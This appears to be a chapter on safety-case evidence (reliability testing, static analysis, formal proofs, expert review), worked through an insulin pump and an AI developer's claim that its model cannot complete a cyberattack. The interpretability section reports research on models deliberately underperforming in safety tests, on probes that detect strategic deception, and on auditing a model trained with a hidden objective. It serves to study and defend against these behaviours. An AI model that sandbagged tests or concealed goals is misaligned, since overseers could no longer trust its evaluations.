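Engineers can try to reach a reliability target by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, but the gains tend to shrink. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them achieves less. Littlewood and Strigini show data from a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while its total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380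 to 74,364.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, extended a similar trend for a small experimental program. They estimated that its developers would have to remove 17 faults to reach a rate of one failure per billion hours. Finding the last fault would take about 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and the tests ran a thousand times faster.

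Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, this gives about one system failure in a hundred million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the probability of a system failure in an hour could be as high as one in a hundred. People who work separately can still make the same mistake, especially where the problem is hard. Testing whether joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

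A good track record also adds only limited confidence. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten. For an observer with no prior view of the method, the probability that the eleventh will also be reliable enough is 11/12. That leaves a one in twelve chance that it won't be, which is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a good record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

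One option is to design the wider system to depend less on the software. At the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, for example, the software-based primary protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Extensive tests after the reactor was licensed supported the revised figure with high confidence.

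In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier work. They denied ever setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though others often reported that they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more. Even a million simulated demands won't reveal a failure if the simulator never produces the demand that causes it.

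### Does the method work at all?

Daniels and Tudor accept that testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates, but they also object to the method itself because its formula treats every run as having the same chance of failure. They argue that this is seldom true of software. For example, if a program gives a wrong answer when its 16-bit counter returns to zero after 65,535, it will pass 65,535 runs and fail the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failure, and fail the next day. They allow that the method may suit some simple programs that keep no memory of earlier runs.

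Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the conditions of the method, which treats executions as repeated independent trials. Engineers must define a trial, including the state in which it starts. If they reset the memory before each trial, the counter cannot carry anything over. The date is an input to the leap-day program, so a test that never includes 29 February has not covered the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, likewise call the failure to sample the dates a textbook mistake. They think the method suits reactor protection systems, where demands may be a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next.

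The defenders are right about the mathematics, but the examples show how easily engineers can make such a mistake without noticing. Suppose the pump measures time with a 32-bit counter of milliseconds, which overflows after 49.7 days. If the engineers restart the pump before each of their 46,050 blockages, their trials will be independent but none will reveal the problem, and patients may leave the pump on for months. Resetting the memory makes the formula valid only for a pump that users also reset before each demand. For any other pump, the tests must also sample different times since the last restart. Engineers can only sample the conditions they have thought of, and the code can contain a counter that none of them has thought about.

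Ladkin also agrees with Daniels and Tudor that developers cannot safely take a number from the table in Part 7 of IEC 61508 and assume that it applies to their software. The table lists the failure-free experience needed for each safety integrity level, up to 460,000 demands or 4.6 billion hours for the highest level at 99% confidence.

Daniels and Tudor instead recommend formal methods, backed by testing, and point to aviation's record. They write that in nearly 30 years no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini also find aviation's safety record extraordinarily impressive. But they observe that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, and that it omits the steps needed to show how likely the next aircraft's software is to reach the required level.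 A service record also cannot show that high confidence was justified before service began.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about the software before they test it. They may have analysed the code or used parts of it before. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every range of possible failure rates. Few people could honestly supply one. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask experts for only one or two beliefs, and then use the most pessimistic distribution consistent with those beliefs. Later researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference.

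Assuming the worst case can be very pessimistic. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. In the worst case, the other 1% is the probability that it fails every time. The expert's overall probability of failure on the next demand is then about one in a hundred, a thousand times worse than the original claim. A few successful tests greatly reduce this figure because they rule out a system that always fails.

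*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, and is already 90% sure that it is no more than one in 10,000. The most pessimistic interpretation of that prior belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 1,000, where testing is least likely to expose unacceptable software. If demands are independent, the assessor then needs 2,663 failure-free demands, compared with 4,603 under the simple formula. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 5,103, more than under the simple formula, because that formula does not provide a 99% probability that the claim is true.

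Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, instead calculate how likely the software is to handle its next demands without failure. If the assessor who starts 90% sure has seen 5,000 clean demands, their formula gives a probability of at least 89.8% that the next 1,000 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior belief would put it at 83%. Further clean testing could never raise the assessor's guaranteed figure above 90.5%, because on the pessimistic reading the software's failure rate is never better than one in 10,000 demands. To go higher, the assessor needs evidence for a stronger prior belief.

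These calculations still assume that demands are independent, but failures often come in clusters, for example when bad weather puts an aircraft's control system under strain for several minutes. Salako and Zhao show that doubts about independence can cause a long run of successes to eventually *lower* confidence in the system, unless the assessor starts with enough confidence.

For example, one program might fail independently on one demand in 10,000, which gives it about a 37% chance of completing a test of 10,000 demands without a failure. Another might fail on one demand in a hundred, but in such long clusters that the test will usually miss them. If the second program has a 99% chance of a clean test, a clean test is evidence that the program being tested is the less reliable one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*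 (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubts about independence in the calculation, so that assessors do not have to assume it.

### Claims that an AI model lacks an ability

The AI developer claims that the model cannot complete the cyberattack. For this claim, the event that the testers hope not to see is a success, and one completed attack would refute it. Suppose the model fails in all of 100 attempts. Solving the formula for p gives

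p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295,

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. With 500 failed attempts, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

A success rate below 3% is not the same as inability. If the true rate were just under that limit, a user would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in another 100 attempts. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance would be 63%. Attempts may take little effort, and an attacker may need only one success. The developer therefore has to say how many attempts the claim allows for, or show that the safeguards would stop a user who kept trying.

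The limit also applies only to the set-up that the developer tested. Three common reasons why a model might fail at something it could do are:

- **Weak prompting.** The instructions may not lead the model to a workable plan.
- **Too few attempts.** The model may need many tries, or more time on each.
- **Missing tools.** The attack may require a program that the testers did not connect.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Repeating a test does not make up for poor elicitation. If an attack needs a tool the model doesn't have, 100 attempts will all fail for the same reason, and the developer will learn little more from them than from the first.

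The pump's engineers can draw demands at random from ordinary use because patients do not look for the input that causes an overdose. The developer has to allow for attackers, who look for whatever works. Suppose the developer tries twenty styles of prompt, of which nineteen never work and one works 30% of the time. The average success rate across the styles is 1.5%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed in 30% of attempts. To support a claim of inability, the developer needs to know the success rate under the best set-up that an attacker could realistically find.

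In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) describes a set-up as the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, which includes the users and their tasks. Since a change to any of these may affect the results, Huang treats counts from a test suite as applying only to that suite, unless there is a separate reason to extend them.

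The developer can test the elicitation as well as the model. It can give the model an easier attack that the model is known to be able to complete. If the model fails, the fault is probably in the set-up. The developer can also improve the prompt, add tools and allow more time, one change at a time, and record how far the model gets. Suppose the attack has ten steps, and the model reaches step four at first, step six with a better prompt and step nine with another tool. It still hasn't completed an attack, but the claim that it can't is now much weaker, because one more improvement might be enough. The failures would be far more convincing evidence of inability if the model had stayed at step four throughout.

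People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by adding a safety margin.

Their sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again). It also allows for further training with over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

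This kind of margin is a forecast, and elicitation tests can help set it. If better prompts and tools have recently taken the model from step four to step nine, a margin of one step is too small. The developer also has to notice when users have exceeded the margin, but reports from the field are unlikely to reveal this.

The same sketch shows why developers argue from inability. It defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A developer relying on failure-free operation alone would need about 46 million years of it to show with 99% confidence that the risk is below that threshold. Buhl and colleagues instead divide the claim into claims about specific dangerous abilities and propose testing whether the model has them. Those tests can be finished before release, but they support the claim about deaths only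 if the list of abilities is complete and the model could not cause such an event without one of them.

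## What analysis can show

Dijkstra wanted a demonstration that took the circuit's internal structure into account. Engineers analyzing software do this by reasoning from the code, or from a mathematical model of it, to conclusions about whole groups of inputs, including those that nobody will ever run.

### Four ways to cover untried cases

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. One common method tracks the range of values a calculation can produce. Suppose the pump calculates a correcting dose by subtracting 6 from the blood sugar reading and dividing the result by the patient's sensitivity, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar. If readings lie between 2 and 30 and sensitivities between 1 and 5, the tool calculates that the dose lies between −4 and 24 units. This range covers every possible reading and includes negative doses, which the programmer may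 have forgotten about.

A tool that tracks only ranges can raise false alarms because it does not track how values are related. If the code subtracts the reading from itself, the answer is always 0, but the tool calculates a range from −28 to 28. Engineers call such a tool sound if its range always includes every value that can occur. A sound tool will not miss a possible overdose, though it may warn of an impossible one. Many other tools search for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. They raise fewer false alarms but miss some errors, so a clean report cannot show that the dose never exceeds the limit.

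Worst-case execution time analysis applies similar reasoning to the clock. The tool divides the code into short stretches, calculates the longest that each can take on a given processor, and finds the slowest path through them. The engineers then add the delays from other tasks. Suppose the alarm code needs at most 300 milliseconds of processor time, and a more urgent dosing task interrupts it for 100 milliseconds in every 250. The longest wait, R, satisfies

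R = 300 + 100 × ⌈R / 250⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Starting from R = 300 gives 500, and putting 500 back in gives 500 again, so the alarm code always finishes within half a second. In tests it might never take more than 400 milliseconds, because the inputs that make the alarm code use more than 200 milliseconds of processor time may never come up.

Such limits tend to be pessimistic. If the calculation gives 1.3 seconds and the software is allowed one second, the alarm may still never be late, but the engineers haven't proved it.

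In model checking, a program checks every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. A model of the alarm might record whether the battery is low, whether the tube is blocked, whether a menu is open, and whether the alarm is off, waiting or sounding. That makes 24 combinations. If one of them breaks a requirement, the program prints the steps that lead to it: the battery runs low, the patient opens a menu, the tube blocks, and the alarm keeps waiting because nobody closes the menu. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such variables give about a billion, so engineers have to leave some details out of the model.

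A formal proof derives the claim by logic and can cover infinitely many cases. When engineers write the proof in a language such as Rocq or Lean, a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

### A proof of the dose limit

Suppose the pump delivers insulin in pulses of 0.05 units. Let R be the dose that the software has calculated, N the prescribed limit, and k the number of pulses delivered so far, all counted in pulses. The code works like this:

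1. Set k to 0.
2. If k < R and k + 1 ≤ N, deliver a pulse, add 1 to k and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The claim is that k never exceeds N. At the start, k is 0 and N is not negative, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds before some repetition of step 2. The software delivers a pulse only if k + 1 ≤ N, so the new count is also within the limit. If it delivers nothing, k stays the same. By induction, the claim holds after any number of repetitions. The proof does not use the blood sugar reading or R, so the limit holds even if a broken sensor leads the software to calculate an absurd dose.

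The proof is correct for its model, in which k can be any whole number, however large. A real pump might store k in eight bits of memory, which can hold values only up to 255. Suppose a patient's limit and calculated dose are both 300 pulses, or 15 units. When the software adds 1 to a count of 255, the count returns to 0. It never reaches 300, so the pump keeps delivering insulin until something else stops it.

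The specification can also be wrong. It limits only the size of each dose, so the software could order two full doses five minutes apart without violating it. A worn motor might also release 0.06 units per pulse, so 200 pulses would deliver 12 units instead of 10. In either case, the leaf claim about what the software commands would still be true, but it would give little support to the claim above it, that the makers have dealt with hypoglycaemia.

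Each method depends on assumptions of this sort:

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of ranges | Every value that the stated inputs can produce | Inputs stay within the stated ranges; the tool is sound and interprets the code as the compiler does |
| Worst-case execution time | Every path through the code | The limits on repeated steps are right; the model of the processor and its memory is accurate; the list of interrupting tasks is complete |
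| Model checking | Every state that the model can reach | The model includes the events that matter; the checked property expresses the requirement; the software follows the model |
| Formal proof | Every case that meets the theorem's conditions | The conditions are true of the real system; the theorem expresses the requirement; the proof checker is sound; compiler and hardware behave as described |

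### Static analysis of the C-130J

One of the best-known records of static analysis on safety-critical software comes from the Hercules C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Granville and Harrison (1998) describe how the UK Ministry of Defence, which was about to take delivery, had outside firms analyse the code. Engineers have often cited the results as a test of the DO-178B standard. Peter Amey, of the software company Praxis, wrote in 2004 that the code had been cleared to level A or B, the standard's two most demanding levels. If so, every error the analysts found had remained after one of the strictest development processes in use.

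Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams and later co-wrote the criticism of statistical testing with Tudor, remembers it differently. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, he says that the analysts worked in parallel with the developers and that most of the software had not yet been through the full DO-178B process. Lloyd's Register analysed about half the code and the firm Aerosystems the other half. In another message there, Daniels says they covered only levels A and B because analysing everything would have cost too much.

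The published rates vary enormously. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Daniels analysed it personally and found that the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. The best had four per thousand. Its authors had used SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada that they can analyse mathematically. But an "anomaly" could be anything from a defect affecting the safety of flight to a spelling mistake in a document, as Daniels recalls in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*. So the figures can't be set beside the yardstick that the safety consultancy Adelard quotes from McDermid and Kelly, by which about one *fault* per thousand lines is world class. (Even at that rate, a pump with 20,000 lines of code would contain about twenty faults.)

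Daniels, who was there, gives a specific reason for the high rates, so the C-130J is poor evidence about what static analysis finds after software has passed DO-178B. Daniels still thinks the data show fewer defects in the SPARK program than in the average Ada program, and fewer in Ada than in C, but the comparison includes only one SPARK program. Andy German's 2003 article is the usual source for the figures, and a critic whom Daniels (2014) quotes in *OpenSSL Bug* found it difficult to draw any conclusions from them because of what the article leaves out. The project does show that analysts can find a great many discrepancies by reading and calculating, before testing is complete.

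### Bugs in verified systems

A better-designed study looked at software with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data on several servers. The hard part of such a system is its protocol, the rules by which the servers stay in agreement when machines crash and messages go astray. The researchers read the code and specifications, injected network and disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

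- Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked in the parts of the systems they covered.

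The shim bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. If one server failed to open a file while recovering from a crash, it treated the file as if it had never existed and responded as if the earlier operations had not happened. Another bug was in code generated from the verified part itself. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory and crashed, because the proof did not cover memory use.

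The specification bugs did no damage in the existing systems, but they show that a proof can cover less than people think. IronFleet had code to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to specify that protection. Two of the tool bugs were potentially more serious because they could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

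The study covered only three prototypes and 16 bugs, and the researchers concentrated on the code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the pattern suggests that if the pump's engineers prove the dose limit, they should look hardest at the code that passes readings in from the sensor and commands out to the motor. Tests are good at finding bugs there, and the researchers built a set that detects 13 of the 16.

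### Proofs of compiled programs

Since 2017, engineers have extended proofs to the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, so they no longer have to trust the compiler. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof that covers a whole Linux process running such a program on the x86 processors common in PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first published proof to do so. This approach includes the library code in the proof, which would have made several of the assumptions that failed in the 2017 study harder to overlook.

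Proofs have also become easier to produce. The same month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude and the engineers started with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a theorem that no input of the permitted size makes the program crash, misuse memory or fail one of the test's own checks. Rocq's checker confirmed Claude's proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs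 overrun a block of memory.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and run within a fixed amount of memory. The proofs use models of Linux and the processor. They do not cover failures that arise between threads, in libraries loaded while the program runs, or from faulty hardware.

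These theorems establish what no amount of fuzzing could. But for the pump, a theorem of this kind would be irrelevant to the leaf claim unless the original test checked the dose, because software that orders 50 units of insulin and then exits normally has not crashed.

### What cheaper proof does not remedy

An AI model's mistakes matter less in a proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to code written by hand.

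The checker gives no such protection against a bad theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately wrong step of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated this into formal language but restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. Someone could make the same mistake with the pump by proving the dose limit under a condition that no real prescription meets.

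Models of code have a similar problem. In one benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, formal descriptions written by leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real software. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in concluding that specifications need expert attention, but anyone can check their algebra example.

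The engineers can test a theorem by damaging the code on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did to IronFleet, and seeing whether the proof fails. If they delete the comparison with N from the pump's code and the tools still prove the dose limit, the theorem is worthless. They can also run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic's team did something like this with an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, after Claude had written a proof about the interpreter. It agreed with the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the remaining 850 or so involved known oddities. These checks have the same limits as other tests.

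Proofs at the level of compiled code leave fewer things to trust, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking. Keles would prefer people to name the proved properties rather than call software "formally verified". A safety case should name them anyway, so that readers can compare them with its claims.

### From a proof to a safety case

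The practical question is how to connect a result from a proof tool to a leaf claim, and keep it connected as the system changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate most of this work. Their method starts from a safety case whose claims are in place but whose evidence is partly missing:

1. An engineer rewrites each software requirement in restricted English, using templates.
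2. A program translates the sentence into a formal statement.
3. A suitable tool checks that statement against a model of the robot's software. One tool searches for forbidden sequences of events, another calculates probabilities, and a third helps to construct proofs.
4. Another program turns the result into an item of evidence and attaches it to the claim.

For the pump, the requirement might become "the dose count never exceeds the prescribed limit". The safety case would then claim that the software implements this requirement. This claim would be supported by a second claim, that a tool has verified the requirement, and the tool's result would be the evidence for the second claim. When somebody changes the model, the programs can repeat the checks and replace the old evidence. In ordinary practice, a proof report can still be cited in support of a claim long after the design has changed.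 Yan and colleagues tried the method on four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

The step between the two claims is the weak point, because the tool verifies a requirement of the model while the claim above it is about the software. If the model treats k as an ordinary whole number and the code stores it in eight bits, the automated evidence will be wrong about the pump even though it is up to date and traceable. The engineers therefore need a further claim that the code matches the model, supported by separate evidence. Someone also has to confirm that the restricted English still means what the original requirement meant.

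### Does interpretability count as analysis?

The AI developer cannot currently prove that the model is unable to complete the cyberattack, because nobody knows how to state that claim as a theorem. The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to analyse, but the model's capabilities depend on billions of numbers set in training, and "completes the attack" has no definition in terms of those numbers. Interpretability is the nearest substitute, and whether it counts as analysis depends on the technique.

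Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity down into "features", which they then label by looking at the text that activates each one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such networks on the same model with the same data and changed only the random starting values. In one large example, from the language model Llama 3 8B, the resulting sets shared only 30% of their features. Two competent teams could therefore produce quite different lists of a model's features, even before any disagreement about labels. Such results are not repeatable enough for analysis. A developer who finds no feature for a hacking skill has also learned little, because another run might have found one.

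A probe is a formula that adds up parts of a model's internal activity, with fixed weights, and raises a flag when the total passes a threshold. Once the weights and threshold are set, everyone gets the same result from the same record, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built one for Llama 3.3 70B and tried it on situations that included deliberate underperformance in safety tests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence against deception.

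Suppose the developer applies a probe with these error rates to 500 failed attempts at the attack. The probe should flag about five attempts if the model was trying every time, and at least 475 if it was failing on purpose every time. A count near five would be strong evidence against widespread underperformance. But the model might have held back only in the two attempts that it could have completed, and those two flags would be hard to distinguish from the five false ones unless somebody read all seven records closely. The error rates may also not apply to cyberattacks, because they come from ordinary conversation. A cyberattack can involve writing deceptive messages, which might set off the probe even when the model is doing its best.

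Interpretability is more useful when the aim is to find something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded using interpretability along with other methods, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Such a discovery can refute a claim that a model has no hidden aim, much as a single overdose refutes a claim about the pump. Failing to find a hidden aim is far weaker evidence that there is none, since nobody knows how much of the model's internal activity the search has covered. For now, the developer can use a well-measured probe to support the narrow claim that the model was not holding back in most of the recorded attempts. The claim that the model cannot complete the attack still depends on the attempts themselves.

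## What expert review can show

A proof can establish that the pump never delivers more than N pulses, but somebody still has to judge whether N is a safe limit for the patient. Safety engineers use experts for three rather different jobs:

- inspecting an artefact, such as code or a hazard log, for errors
- estimating a quantity that nobody can measure, such as the chance of a catastrophic failure
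- judging whether the other evidence is good enough.

Being good at one of these tasks doesn't mean an expert will be good at the others. For example, a programmer who is excellent at spotting mistakes in code may be unable to estimate how often the pump will harm a patient.

### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers can study inspection fairly easily, because they can give reviewers a program with known errors and count how many they find. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a small program with 15 known errors. Some of them ran the program and others inspected the code in groups. The number of errors found ranged from one to nine and averaged about five. Inspection did about as well as running the program, but the most effective methods used two people who worked separately and then pooled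 their findings.

Reviewers and testers also tend to find different errors. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby had professional programmers and students look for faults by reading code and by two kinds of testing. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, though the students' results were mixed. Readers were better at finding faults in interfaces, where one part of a program passes data to another, while people who tested the program against its specification were better at finding faults in control flow. For the pump, this suggests that a reviewer has a good chance of noticing that one routine sends a dose in units and another reads it in pulses. A test may be more likely to reveal an alarm that doesn't sound until the patient closes a menu.

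In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), graduate students inspected requirements documents. Reviewers with a general checklist did no better than reviewers with no guidance. Giving each reviewer a particular class of fault to look for raised the detection rate by roughly 35%. The meetings afterwards produced no net gain, because teams dropped about as many faults that individual reviewers had found as they discovered new ones.

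These experiments are old and used small programs and documents, so nobody should apply their detection rates directly to the code of a modern pump. But the experiments give good reason to expect one reviewer to miss a lot, and a second reviewer to miss different things.

This limits what a clean review can show. Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the dose code contains a serious error, and that a reviewer would find such an error one time in three. If the reviewer reports nothing, the chance that the error is there falls only to

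(0.2 × 2/3) / (0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

A second clean review brings it down to 10%, and a third to about 7%. Even these figures assume the reviewers miss errors independently, but a subtle error will probably escape all three.

According to Hawkins and Kelly's table, review cannot *directly* show that software meets a requirement. This is because the reviewer has to predict what the code will do from an understanding of the processor, motor and sensor, and that understanding may be wrong. If the reviewer records the reasoning in enough detail for others to repeat it, the result begins to resemble analysis.

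### Claims that a list is complete

Review matters most for claims such as "all hazards have been identified and recorded". *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses this claim as its main example, with the hazard log as the evidence. The log lists the hazards that the engineers found, so a reader needs knowledge from outside the log to judge whether any are missing.

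Other types of evidence offer little help in finding missing hazards before release. Testers need to know what to test for, and analysts can only calculate the consequences of events included in their analysis. Field experience can reveal a missing hazard, as it did with the allergic reactions to earlier pumps, but only after the hazard has affected somebody. The pump's makers therefore have to argue that people who understand insulin, plastics, software and patients searched systematically until they found no more hazards. The AI developer has the same difficulty showing that a list of ways to carry out the cyberattack, or of tools that might help its model, is complete.

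A method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of how many hazards a search has missed. Two teams look for hazards separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 and the second finds 16, including 12 that the first also found. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all hazards. Its 16 would then be 60% of a total of about 27. Together the teams found 24, so about three are probably still missing.

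The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to hold. If both teams consist of software engineers, they may find nearly all the same software hazards and never think of allergies, and the estimate will be much too low. The method is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at confirming that it is complete. If the teams had found only two hazards in common, the estimate would be 160, and the engineers would know that they had missed most of the hazards. A large overlap could mean that the search was thorough or that the two teams think alike. Adding a toxicologist would probably uncover more of the missing hazards than adding a third team of programmers.

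### Estimating what nobody can measure

Major accidents are too rare for past statistics to give a good estimate of their risk, so safety cases often use experts' estimates instead. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) drew on research from psychology, economics and forecasting to ask whether these estimates deserve the extra weight people give them.

Rae and Alexander point out that "expert" has two meanings. It can mean someone whose judgement gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or someone whose forecasts are especially accurate. Developers usually choose experts in the first sense and hope that they are also experts in the second. Rae and Alexander consider three reasons why they might be.

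One reason to consult experts is that they have information that others lack. This should help most when there are plenty of past cases, but even then the advantage can be small. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who dealt with mortality risks at work, estimated those risks only slightly better than lay people did. For events whose outcome nobody knows yet, the advantage disappears. Experts still tend to give narrower ranges than lay people, so they are more confident without being more accurate.

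Experience improves people's estimates only if they find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but an engineer who estimates that a system will fail once in 100,000 years never does. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts who endorse such a figure are really approving the system's design and how the developers built it, even if they express their approval as a probability.

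Alternatively, some people may be good at forecasting in general. In a large forecasting competition, certain people did consistently well, but most of the questions were about politics and other news. Rae and Alexander say that these people may have done well because they knew more about current affairs.

Expert review is most likely to be informative about causes. Experts may well have an advantage when the outcome depends on a few well-understood laws from a single field. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature with predicting how the world's governments will respond. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how quickly pressure builds up behind a blockage in the pump's tube, but has no obvious advantage in estimating how many patients will sleep through the alarm. A security specialist may be able to explain why the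 AI model failed at step six of the attack, but predicting whether anyone will find a way past that step within a year is much more like predicting how governments will respond.

Rae and Alexander call the advantage from causal knowledge plausible, and the evidence supports little more than that. They cite the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, who argued that a little knowledge of a field improves accuracy but that more adds nothing. The research on experts' risk estimates is also poor. The "experts" in one influential early study included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. A later review of eight other studies found that none had measured accuracy, only whether experts and lay people gave different answers, which they did. The main objection to experts' estimates is therefore that nobody has shown them to be accurate, which is still a serious problem for a developer who wants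 to use one as evidence.

### Testing the experts

One answer is to measure how good each expert is. In the Classical Model, a method associated with the risk analyst Roger Cooke, the organisers first ask "seed" questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time. When the organisers combine answers to the real question, they give more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

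Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the method was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and that it has informed policy on aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of critical utilities. Researchers still dispute whether it works. According to Rae and Alexander, Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so a person who knows little about the subject could outscore an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration won't carry over to the real question.

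The biosecurity researcher Mark Burgman takes a similar view to Cooke's. In Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, he says that the only guide to how well someone will judge an unknown fact is their past performance on similar questions. For the pump, the organisers could find similar questions about how often tubes block or users misread a screen. They would struggle to find any about disasters that have never happened, where safety cases most need experts.

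### Several experts

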